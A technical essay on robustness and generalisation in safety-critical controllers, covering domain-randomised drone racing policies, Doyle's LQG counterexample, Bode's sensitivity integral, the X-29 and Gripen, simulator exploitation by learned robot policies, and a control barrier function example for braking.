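# Robustness and generalisation as design requirements for safety-critical autonomous controllers

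## What robustness and generalisation mean for a controller

A controller is the rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands. It is robust if it behaves acceptably for every version of the system, and every outside influence, that its designers say it must tolerate. It generalises if it behaves acceptably in conditions that played no part in its design or training. Both properties matter most where failure can injure people, as in aircraft, cars and reactors. They are easy to confuse, partly because the fields that use the two words disagree about what they mean.

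### Feedback, models and learned policies

In a small racing drone with four propellers, the drone is the plant, the physical system under control. Its controller repeatedly measures position, velocity, tilt, turning rates and propeller speeds and sets four motor commands, in a loop called feedback. If a gust pushes the drone to the left, the next measurement shows an error and the controller corrects it, even though nobody predicted the gust. With a perfect model and still air, engineers could compute every command in advance and never measure anything. The University of Notre Dame course slides *Stability, Robustness and Performance* summarise this as "No uncertainty No need for feedback".

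Feedback also has drawbacks. Åström (2019) notes in *Feedback Fundamentals* that it can cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. A drone that corrects too strongly given the lag in its motors overshoots further with each correction and may well crash.

A designer needs a description of the drone to decide how hard it should correct. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) raced two quadcopters, one 3-inch and one 5-inch, around a figure-eight track of seven gates. Their equations of motion have sixteen state variables and about two dozen coefficients, most of which they estimated from manual flights. The equations with those best estimates filled in are the nominal model. It leaves out gyroscopic effects and battery drain, although the real drones went from full charge to nearly empty over three short flights. A drone also faces disturbances,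 which are outside influences that the controller did not command, such as gusts and pushes.

Engineers can derive a controller from the nominal model or have a program learn one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) contrasts optimal control, which traditionally begins with mathematical models and the design of feedback laws, with reinforcement learning, which relies on interaction and experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy, as a learned controller is usually called, to increase the total reward. The racing reward was the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation, with a score of −10 for a collision. The policy was a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons. Training took 100 million steps of a hundredth of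 a second each, equivalent to about eleven and a half days of flying.

Training involves too many crashes to use real drones, so the policy learns in simulation. It then loses performance when it moves to the real plant, a loss known as the simulation-to-reality gap. One remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies physical parameters, disturbances or scenes at random during training so that the policy does not overfit to a single plant. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual version to a 2017 object detector that was trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and that located real objects to about 1.5 cm. A year later, another group applied the method to physics by randomising mass, friction, damping and latency.

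Ferede and colleagues trained specialist policies, each for one drone, with every parameter varying by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% around its nominal value. They also trained one general policy on parameter ranges designed to cover both drones.

### One notation for both requirements

The policy is $\pi$, and $\theta$ is the list of numbers that describe the plant and its surroundings, such as mass, thrust, motor lag and wind strength. $J(\pi, \theta)$ is the policy's performance under $\theta$. This setup follows Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who call $\theta$ the context in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, a context stays fixed during a run and determines everything about the problem except the set of available commands. $J$ averages over uncontrolled randomness, such as moment-to-moment turbulence.

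The choice of $J$ deserves more care than it usually gets. In simulation on the 3-inch drone, the general policy earned a higher mean reward than the 30% specialist (64.7 against 60.0), but it crashed in 5.4% of 1,000 runs and the specialist crashed in none. For a safety requirement, $J$ should probably be something like the chance of finishing without a crash.

Robustness requires performance above a threshold everywhere in a declared set $\Theta$, the uncertainty set:

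$$J(\pi, \theta) \ge J_{\min} \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) analyse robustness as the stability of a target under changes to something else, within a stated domain of changes and up to a stated tolerance. Here the target is performance, the domain is $\Theta$ and the threshold expresses the tolerance. The words "for every" are important because, on their account, all cases in the domain count equally, so one unlikely outlier is enough to break robustness. They also think a universal domain makes little sense, since performance always drops under some conditions. A claim that a controller is robust is therefore incomplete unless $\Theta$ is specified.

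Generalisation requires the same threshold at values that the designers did not use:

$$J(\pi, \theta) \ge J_{\min} \quad \text{for } \theta \in \Theta_{\text{test}}, \text{ where } \Theta_{\text{test}} \text{ shares no member with } \Theta_{\text{train}}.$$

How hard it is to generalise depends on where the test values come from. They may be fresh draws from the training distribution. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test if training already sampled the full range, because it shows little more than that the policy has not memorised its examples. Test values may also lie outside the training range in one or more parameters, which is extrapolation. An intermediate case, which is easy to miss, combines familiar values in a new way, such as testing a heavy drone in wind after training on heavy drones in still air and light drones in wind.

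The survey's objective is less strict than the formula above because it averages over the test conditions, and a good average can hide a condition in which the drone always crashes. Researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is training performance minus test performance. A small gap does not show that a policy performs well, since a policy that fails equally everywhere has no gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend the measure only as a supplement, and the drone flights support this advice. On the 3-inch craft, the 30% specialist had the smallest gap between simulation and real flight, averaging about 7 points of reward against about 18 for the 10% specialist. But the 10% specialist flew better, earning roughly 60 points in real flight to the 30% specialist's 54.

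Experimenters can test the two requirements separately on one machine. *MSACL* (2025), which presents a method for learning stabilising controllers, tests them on a simulated quadrotor that must follow a path. The robustness test adds noise to the dynamics, and the generalisation test uses reference paths very different from those in training. The learned policies handled both, although performance fell under extreme disturbances or large departures from the training conditions.

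### Where one requirement turns into the other

The same flight can test either robustness or generalisation, depending on the range of conditions the designers declared. The 3-inch drone has a thrust coefficient of 14.3, and the 5-inch drone has one of 27.1. A policy specialised for the 3-inch drone, with a declared range of 30% around that drone's value, covers coefficients only up to 18.6, so flying the 5-inch drone tests its generalisation. The general policy trained on coefficients from 10 to 30, with similarly wide ranges for the other parameters. The 5-inch drone falls within those ranges, so the same flight tests that policy's robustness.

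Ranges can cover less than they appear to. For the strength with which each motor rolls the craft, the scheme drew a common value between 200 and 800 and let each of the four motors differ from it by up to 50. As published, this appears to mean that no two motors could differ by more than 100. The measured values for the 3-inch drone run from 479 to 650, so on that reading no draw could have produced that drone, although each value on its own falls within the range. The general policy still flew it, so it apparently extrapolated a little.

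Some changes cannot be expressed as an interval of parameter values. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained a walking policy with heavy randomisation of the simulator's parameters, then added a springlike stiffness to the joints that the training simulator had not contained. When commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, the robot reached 0.00 m/s with this policy and 0.36 m/s with one trained using artificial disturbances to the joint torques. No range of masses or frictions is equivalent to a spring in the joint. An engineer who thinks of the spring can add it to $\theta$ and randomise it too, but cannot do the same for effects that nobody has identified.

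Generalising to a different kind of machine is harder still. The racing policy outputs four motor commands, so $J(\pi, \theta)$ is undefined for a drone with six propellers. He and Xu argue more generally that robots with different bodies need a matching set of observations and actions before any comparison means much. Some new tasks are easier to accommodate than others. Another track may only need a different $\theta$, because gate positions are numbers and the racing policy observes the next two gates. Landing on the deck of a moving ship would need a new reward and probably new sensors.

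### Four kinds of controller

A controller can have both properties, either one alone, or neither. The drone experiment gives clear examples of two of these four combinations. The table shows the policies that Ferede and colleagues flew on the 3-inch drone in 12-second flights.

| Policy | Gates passed, simulated 3-inch | Gates passed, real 3-inch | Crash rate, simulated 5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|
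| Specialist, 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 100% |
| Specialist, 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 100% |
| Specialist, 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 100% |
| Specialist, 30% | 41 | 37 | 99.8% |
| General | 42 | 31 | 1.2% |

The 0% policy is a brittle specialist. It was the fastest in simulation but failed on the drone its model described, because it could not handle the model's small errors. The 10% policy is a robust specialist. It tolerates those errors and a draining battery, but crashes every time on the other craft.

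A robot-arm controller can generalise to new tasks and still be fragile. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that perturbs manipulation tasks, for instance by moving an object, blocking the arm's path or shifting the camera calibration. Existing general-purpose policies averaged between 28.0% and 47.9% on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports results for one such model, π0.5, after fine-tuning on eight tasks with ten demonstrations each. The fine-tuned model averaged 70.1% on tasks held out from that training. This average conceals its fragility to shifts in camera calibration, under which it scored only 20.8%, compared with 91.7% when the robot's own state shifted.

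Controllers that are both robust and general are rarer, and the evidence for them is weaker. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) describes a learned controller for several different plants, including two masses joined by a spring, a chemical reactor and a small Crazyflie drone. On the spring system, it kept tracking its target under limits on command size and rate that were absent from its training, while a conventional linear controller failed. It also withstood noise and disturbances on both the spring system and the reactor. However, the hardware test covered only the drone's altitude, and the linear controller was a weak baseline because it was designed without regard to command limits.

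The general racing policy could be classed as a robust generalist if it is measured against the 3-inch drone alone, or as a robust specialist in a large family of quadcopters if it is measured against its own wide training ranges.

### How three fields use the words

Robustness is the central term in control theory. The *Stability, Robustness and Performance* slides define it as stability and performance in the presence of unknown dynamics, which the engineer checks for a set of systems. Engineers often summarise it with a stability margin, which is how far the plant can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, calls the term overloaded, since it can mean either quickly countering an outside disturbance or tolerating errors in the model's parameters. The definition above covers both senses by including disturbances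 in $\theta$. Control engineers have less use for "generalisation", because a guarantee for a declared set of plants implies nothing about plants outside it.

In machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on data it has not seen, usually from the same source as the training data. Researchers disagree about what robustness adds. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) defines a learning algorithm as robust if its error on a test sample stays close to its error on a similar training sample, and proves that a weak form of this property is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. Freiesleben and Grote hold that ordinary generalisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. These claims are compatible because the 2010 paper concerns similar samples from an unchanged source, while Freiesleben and Grote mean changes in the environment itself. In practice the distinction is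 often lost because, according to *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, most evaluations measure robustness with the same task metrics, such as accuracy, that they use for generalisation.

"Robustness" and "generalisation" have no settled usage in safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is safe enough to operate. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a single property and extends it to uses that nobody anticipated. A draft ISO/IEC standard is far narrower, covering performance under "locally varying conditions". The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York, calls an algorithm robust if its test performance does not fall much below its training performance, which a machine-learning researcher would call a small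 generalisation gap. In European aviation, the *MLEAP Project* (2023), run for the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, separates the two, with one work package for generalisation guarantees and another for model robustness.

Assurance specialists add that neither property amounts to safety. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, argue that safety belongs to the whole system and that a learned component can only have performance requirements derived from it. They also criticise industry for poor and inconsistent specification of operating domains, the conditions in which a system may run. Both definitions need a declared domain, because without one there is no $\Theta$ to be robust over and no way to tell whether a failure happened inside or outside the domain.

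### The case for randomised training

Domain randomisation attracts designers because it seems to serve both requirements at once. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) proposed it for a drone's vision system in order to improve generalisation and robustness together. The usual training objective gives some reason for doubt. As *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) writes it, the aim is to maximise average performance over the random draws,

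$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\Theta)}\left[ J(\pi, \theta) \right],$$

whereas robustness demands an acceptable result for every one of them. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) warns that an average can be unacceptable where safety depends on conditions that carry little weight in it.

The argument for randomised training is plausible: a policy trained on many randomly drawn plants and disturbances must find behaviour that works across all of them, which makes it robust over that range. If the range is wide enough, the real plant and other settings the policy never trained on will fall inside or close to it, so the policy also generalises.

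## Why controllers tuned to one model fail under unexpected disturbances

The racing policy trained without randomisation failed even on the drone that its model described. This is a recent case of a problem older than machine learning. A controller that an engineer derives by hand and proves optimal for its model can still fail on the real plant. Control theory gives a fairly precise account of how small a difference between the plant and the model can cause this.

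### Measuring the distance to instability

Suppose an engineer cuts the feedback loop at the motors and injects a small sine wave. The wave passes through the plant, the sensors and the controller, and returns with a different amplitude and a lag. The complex number $L(j\omega)$ describes this change at frequency $\omega$. Its magnitude is the ratio of the returning amplitude to the original, and its angle is the phase shift. Because the controller subtracts the measurement from the target, a wave for which $L = -1$ reproduces itself exactly, and the closed loop oscillates with no outside input. Margins measure how far $L$ stays from $-1$.

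The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change, with no change in phase, before the loop becomes unstable. Motors that push harder than the model predicts use up some of this margin. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that the loop can tolerate, with no change in gain, at the frequency where $|L| = 1$. Dividing the phase margin in radians by that frequency gives the extra time delay that would destabilise the loop. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA study of two experimental aircraft, gives the typical flight-control requirement as 45 degrees of phase and 6 decibels of gain in either direction, so the gain can double or halve. One of the aircraft models has a phase margin of 35 degrees at 14.3 rad/s, so about 43 milliseconds of extra delay would make it unstable.

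Each of these margins changes one thing at a time, and that is a weakness. A loop can pass both tests comfortably and still fail when a small change in gain coincides with a small extra lag. The shortest distance from $L$ to $-1$ over all frequencies covers such combinations. Engineers call it the vector margin or, confusingly, the stability margin. It equals $1/M_s$, where $M_s$ is the peak over frequency of the sensitivity $|S| = 1/|1+L|$. A given $M_s$ guarantees at least

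$$\text{phase margin} \ge 2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{2M_s}\right), \qquad \text{upward gain margin} \ge \frac{M_s}{M_s - 1}.$$

The real gain and phase margins may be much larger than the minimums $M_s$ guarantees. However, good margins put no upper limit on $M_s$.

### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s engineers knew that if a controller can measure every state variable of a linear plant exactly, the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost has at least 60 degrees of phase margin, and the system stays stable if the gain is halved or increased without limit. Real controllers rarely measure every variable, so linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, then the standard method for optimal control, adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing variables from noisy measurements and a model of the plant. In 1978 John Doyle showed with a two-variable example that LQG control has no guaranteed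 stability margins.

The plant in the example is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The controller receives only $y$ and sets $u$. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a larger $q$ gives tighter control. The actuator's strength, $m$, equals 1 in the nominal model, and both the filter and the feedback depend on that value.

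The optimal feedback multiplies both estimated variables by $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$, and the optimal filter corrects both estimates with the gain $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Plant and controller together obey a fourth-order equation, and they can be stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. The constant coefficient gives the condition

$$1 + (1-m)\,df > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

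With $q = \sigma = 1$, both gains equal $2+\sqrt{5} \approx 4.24$, and their product is about 17.9. The loop becomes unstable once the actuator is about 5.6% stronger than the model assumes. Applying the standard stability test to the whole polynomial shows that an actuator about 7.9% weaker also destabilises it. The loop's phase margin is about 9 degrees.

The upper margin shrinks to about 0.09% at $q = \sigma = 1000$ and goes to zero as either number grows. Designers of the time often raised these numbers hoping to make a controller less sensitive. Lowering them hardly helps, since $df$ never falls below 16 and so the upper margin never exceeds 6.25%.

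The example is somewhat contrived, because a single noise signal drives both variables. If the designer assumes instead that the noise enters only alongside the command, the upper margin at $\sigma = 1$ is still only about 8%, but assuming a very large amount of this noise restores nearly the full margins of the version with perfect measurements. A skilled designer can therefore often repair an LQG controller. The optimisation does not ensure adequate margins by itself, because its objective function covers only the plant with $m = 1$, so the engineer still has to check them separately.

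### A fixed budget of sensitivity

Doyle's controller is fragile because of how it was designed. Some plants limit every controller, however clever the design. The limit concerns $S(j\omega) = 1/(1+L(j\omega))$, which compares the effect of a disturbance with feedback to its effect without. Where $|S|$ is below 1, feedback suppresses the disturbance, and where it is above 1, feedback amplifies it. For a loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral states that

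$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles of the loop, the rates at which deviations grow when nothing corrects them.

The right-hand side is zero for a stable plant with a stable controller, so any suppression at low frequencies, where gusts and pilot commands matter, comes with an equal amount of amplification at other frequencies. For an unstable plant the total is positive, so amplification exceeds suppression even if the designer sets no performance requirement.

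The integral became widely known among control engineers through Gunter Stein's 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989), later published as Stein (2003). Stein, of Honeywell, compared the conserved quantity to dirt and the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but not remove it. He argued that the designer cannot spread the dirt in an arbitrarily thin layer across infinitely many frequencies, because the loop would have to follow a precise shape over an enormous range, and no physical machine is that predictable. Above some frequency $\Omega_a$, the available bandwidth, the model is no longer accurate enough to shape the loop, so all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

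### The X-29 and the X-59

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. At subsonic speeds its lift acted well ahead of its centre of gravity, so any upward pitch increased the lift and pushed the nose up further. In the worst conditions its unstable pole was at 6 rad/s, so a deviation doubled about every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

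To find the best achievable $M_s$, Stein assumed an idealised sensitivity curve. It rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, the limit of good performance, stays flat at $M_s$ up to $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond that. Inserting this curve into Bode's integral gives

$$\Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M_s = \pi p_u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M_s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p_u + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

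With $p_u = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$ rad/s, the instability contributes 18.85 to the numerator and the desired performance contributes 3, so $M_s \approx 1.73$. This guarantees a phase margin of about 34 degrees, below the usual requirement of 45. A stable aircraft with the same hardware and $\Omega_1$ would have $M_s \approx 1.08$ and a phase margin of at least 55 degrees. To guarantee 45 degrees for the X-29, its engineers would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, roughly twice what they had.

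Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but for the X-29 the ratio was under seven. Several design teams had argued for years about whose control law was at fault before anyone did this calculation. None found a controller that met the military specification, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed that requirement.

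NASA re-examined the calculation in 2025, when the X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to produce a quieter sonic boom, had similar trouble with its margins. Grauer rebuilt six detailed linear models of the X-29 and found that 40 rad/s was a reasonable value for $\Omega_a$, but that the limit came from an actuator with a pole at 20.2 rad/s. Stein had wrongly attributed it to bending of the fuselage and the computer's sampling rate. The first flexible modes began at about 70 rad/s, and the computer sampled each control axis 40 times a second, which was fast enough for the motions that mattered.

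In the model that Grauer analysed component by component, that actuator left a bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and the filters reduced it to 16, and a compensating network in the control law raised it to 40. This is a substantive correction to Stein, who had described available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that no controller could change. Because bandwidth also depends on the control law, the formula is harder to use early in a project, before anyone has designed one. An engineer who had used the actuator's 20 rad/s would have predicted $M_s \approx 3$ and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19 degrees, which is too pessimistic, since the six models have phase margins between 35 and 49 degrees.

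The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a worst-case pole near 3.1 rad/s, and uses the same actuator. But its structure starts to flex at about 33 rad/s, which leaves a narrower band in which to control it. Grauer applied the formula with a plausible $\Omega_a$ of 25 rad/s and compared the result with 203 linear models from across the flight envelope. The formula was too optimistic this time, and fitting the idealised curve to individual models also worked poorly. Margins computed directly from the models were adequate, though often below 45 degrees. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design work.

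Both aircraft needed relief because they combined an unstable airframe with limited bandwidth. The standard figures are meant to cover any change that might occur over the service life of a generic military aircraft. The X-59's engineers worked out lower requirements for this aircraft and its mission, in effect assuming a smaller uncertainty set. That seems defensible for a closely watched research aircraft, but much less so for a product that thousands of people will operate.

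### When the actuators reach their limits

Margins describe small motions, for which doubling the command doubles the response. Every real actuator has a maximum force and a maximum speed, and an unstable plant can outrun both. The simplest case is a deviation $x$ that grows at rate $p$ and a command that can be no larger than $U$:

$$\dot{x} = p x + u, \qquad |u| \le U.$$

Once $x$ exceeds $U/p$, it grows whatever the controller does. No controller with limited actuators can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting point, so a large enough gust or command destabilises even a design with excellent margins.

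Limits on how fast a control surface can move cause trouble sooner. A surface that swings with amplitude $A$ at frequency $\omega$ needs a peak speed of $A\omega$. For example, a surface that can move at 60 degrees per second can follow a 2-degree swing up to 30 rad/s, but a 10-degree swing only up to 6 rad/s. The available bandwidth therefore shrinks as the motions get larger, which is when the controller is working hardest. Stein simulated the idealised X-29 controller with such a limit. Small steps in the command gave a normal response, with about 100% overshoot. Somewhat larger steps drove the surface to its maximum speed, so that its position traced a triangular wave, and steps only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

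On 2 February 1989 a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed on landing during one of its first test flights. The pilot survived. Like the X-29, the Gripen was statically unstable, though it diverged about half as fast. The official conclusions had not been published when Stein lectured that December, but press reports suggested that no hardware had malfunctioned and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Stein argued that a redesign with lower bandwidth could fix this but, because of Bode's integral, would reduce performance. In notes added in 2003, he confirmed that oscillations involving saturated actuators caused the accident, and that the redesigned aircraft crashed again in August 1993 for similar reasons.

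The pilot is part of this loop and can make the oscillation worse by reacting to the delayed response when the surfaces lag behind the stick. FlightGlobal reported that Saab later added eleven software filters to limit stick movements and remove the delay as the surfaces approach their maximum speed. AGARD, NATO's former aerospace research group, lists time delays, rate limits and saturation among the causes of such oscillations. It considers modern control systems especially prone to them because these systems are so powerful and responsive.

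Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident the same way, while admitting that this interpretation is simplified. At low power the reactor was unstable, with a pole of 1.5 to 2 rad/s. When power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted every available control rod at full speed, but the rods had too little effect and moved too slowly. Operators had already switched off the circuits that would have shut the reactor down earlier.

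### How learned policies exploit their simulators

Finding a controller by trial and error instead of deriving it does not remove Doyle's problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a simple policy search on a discrete-time version of his example, using very demanding settings. The search started from 30,000 random policies, whose form did not use the plant's equations, and improved each by gradient steps. The best policy performed about 8% worse than the true optimum on the control objective, and a 1.1% increase in actuator gain was enough to destabilise it. The exact optimum tolerated an increase of only 0.07%, so the policy found by the search was slightly more robust because it was suboptimal.

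Adding more random disturbance during training made the margins smaller still. Such disturbance enters the control loop from outside, whereas a wrong gain changes the loop itself. Redrawing the actuator gain at random during training did enlarge the margins, and widening the range enlarged them further but also reduced performance more. Although the problem was very small, this is good evidence for domain randomisation, provided that the designer randomises whatever will actually be wrong.

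Controllers for fragile plants can also be hard to learn from data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that turns a fixed set of recorded data into a linear controller. The bound is large when small errors in some model parameters greatly change the cost and the data contain little information about those parameters. Some problems that are fragile in Doyle's sense meet both conditions. The bound still applies when the policy is given a longer history of measurements, a common remedy for missing sensors.

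Learned policies have a further weakness, because training actively searches for high scores and a simulator's mistakes are one place to find them. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a statistical version of the problem. If $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ is a policy's average score over $n$ randomly drawn plants, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat{J}_n(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right].$$

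The policy with the best simulated score is overrated on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. If ten policies are equally good and the simulated score of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the one that looks best will be overrated by about 7.7 points on average. Drawing more plants reduces this bias, but it does not correct an error that every simulated plant shares, such as a motor that responds instantly. A policy can rely on such an error in every trial.

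*All You Need Is Low Fidelity (2026)* describes a robotic fish whose policy, when free to command the motor directly in simulation, settled on a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The simplified water model was also reliable only for moderate movements. The team restricted the policy to a few parameters of a swimming gait and never tried the unrestricted policy on the real fish, so the exploit's effect there is unknown. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that early experiments with a four-legged research robot produced a behaviour that scored highly in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce.

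Simulators that are themselves neural networks may be even easier to exploit. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies inside such networks and then tested the policies in a conventional physics model. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in the physics model. Part of the reason may be that a separate network predicts whether the imagined robot has fallen, and its developers trained it only on real states. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator. All 18 then predicted the physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced failing policies. The study covers one robot with one gait and includes no hardware tests.

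### Small perturbations and where they land

A policy can also fail under disturbances far smaller than those it survived in training, if they come in the wrong sequence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024). They attacked a simple walking policy in simulation with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four kinds of random or constant push produced no fall in 1,000 trials. A second policy, which they trained to choose the pushes, made the robot fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock the robot over with a joystick, and three succeeded.

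The next attack targeted a much stronger policy that had taken part in a robotics competition in underground tunnels. Errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own tilt, combined with misleading speed commands, made the robot fall on flat ground both in simulation and on the real machine. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright. The robot's estimator is sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor floors, so the errors used in the attack are similar in size to ordinary ones, although ordinary errors are unlikely to follow such a damaging sequence. Within the permitted ranges, attacks that changed only one of the commands, the tilt estimate or the forces on the feet never succeeded, but attacks that changed any two together did.

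A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned attack within the same limit still made it fall. There are so many possible push sequences that random sampling almost never includes the dangerous ones. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for camera images. Random image noise barely affected learned surgical policies, but small optimised changes cut their success rate by 61% on average.

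Some learned policies amplify tiny differences in state even without an attacker. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that simulated walkers and runners starting from states only 0.0001 apart followed exponentially diverging paths under every learning method it tested, but not when the controller did nothing. This divergence makes a policy's behaviour hard to predict from a few test runs, though it is not in itself a failure, since both paths may be good walks.

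Learned policies are not necessarily more fragile than conventional ones. In simulated tests of drones that follow a target by camera, *Learning to Fly* (2026) found that visual noise reduced the learned policies' reward by 25–27% and that of two classical controllers by 37–39%. The learned policies also survived in more than 97% of cases, compared with about 85–87% for the classical controllers, but they tracked the target somewhat less accurately in perfect conditions.

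### A diagnostic sequence

An engineer can check for the causes in order, either before or after a controller fails. The first step is to test the controller in a second simulator, because margins measured in a simulator that the policy exploits mean little. The next is to vary gain and delay, since they are easy to change and many physical errors act through them. Several of the symptoms below come from *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that matches each source of simulator error with its typical effect on the robot.

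| Step | What to perturb | Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, but use a second, independently built simulator | High score in the first, failure in the second, often with rapid switching of commands | The policy exploits errors in its simulator |
| 2 | Actuator gain, up and down, starting with steps of 1% | Growing oscillation or steady divergence | Small gain margin; an unstable plant can fail in both directions |
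| 3 | Delay between measurement and command | Overshoot, jerky motion, then oscillation | Small phase margin; the model omits actuator or communication lag |
| 4 | Gain and delay together | Failure after passing steps 2 and 3 | Small vector margin |
| 5 | Size of commands and pushes | Normal response to small ones, sudden divergence with large ones, triangular actuator traces | Saturation in force or speed |
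| 6 | Mass, friction, battery voltage and contact, one at a time | Consistent overshoot or undershoot; weak motion as the battery drains; slipping | Wrong parameter; missing battery model; crude contact model |
| 7 | Sensor noise, including errors that persist over time | Failure under persistent errors but not under independent random noise | The policy has overfitted to simple noise |
| 8 | Small perturbations in combination, chosen by a search | Failure where random trials found none | Rare sequences that training did not cover |

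The useful result at each step is the smallest perturbation that causes failure, which the engineer can compare with the errors expected in service. A success rate at one fixed setting is too coarse to show this. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes field tests of an autonomous boat that collects floating waste. The researchers disturbed its thrusters, dynamics and camera separately and then together. The boat still reached its target every time with thrusters 30% weaker than normal, but less efficiently. When they were 50% weaker, it missed on the first approach and had to recover. Disturbing the dynamics barely changed its accuracy but raised its energy use by about a quarter. An engineer who logs control effort as well as success can therefore see that the controller is getting closer to failure before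 it first fails.

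## Why a controller that is safe in one setting may fail in another

A controller can pass every check in the diagnostic sequence, and even have a correct mathematical proof of safety, and still cause an accident in another setting. As Troubitsyna and colleagues put it, formal methods such as theorem proving and model checking give a "context-dependent" proof rather than an absolute one, and engineers do not yet have a systematic way to write down the context. Learned controllers make this harder because training builds in assumptions that nobody chose.

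### What a safety certificate proves

A safe set is a set of states that the plant should never leave. Take a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the actuators can deliver some command $u$ for which

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

This condition allows $h$ to fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is near zero. A controller that always picks a command satisfying it keeps $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a plant that starts in the safe set stays there. But checking the condition requires $\dot h(x,u)$, which depends on how the plant responds to a command, and engineers have to compute it from a model.

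Consider a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. Its tyres can slow it by at most $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g = 9.81$ m/s². From 20 m/s (72 km/h) the stopping distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$ is about 29 m on a dry road with $\mu = 0.7$, and about 102 m on an icy one with $\mu = 0.2$. A natural barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

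$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad \dot h = v\left(\frac{b}{\mu g} - 1\right),$$

where $b$ is the braking rate. Full braking means $b = \mu g$, so $\dot h = 0$ and the condition holds throughout the safe set. At 20 m/s, a rule that keeps a gap of 35 m is therefore provably safe on the dry road. It leaves about 6 m to spare, enough for a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act.

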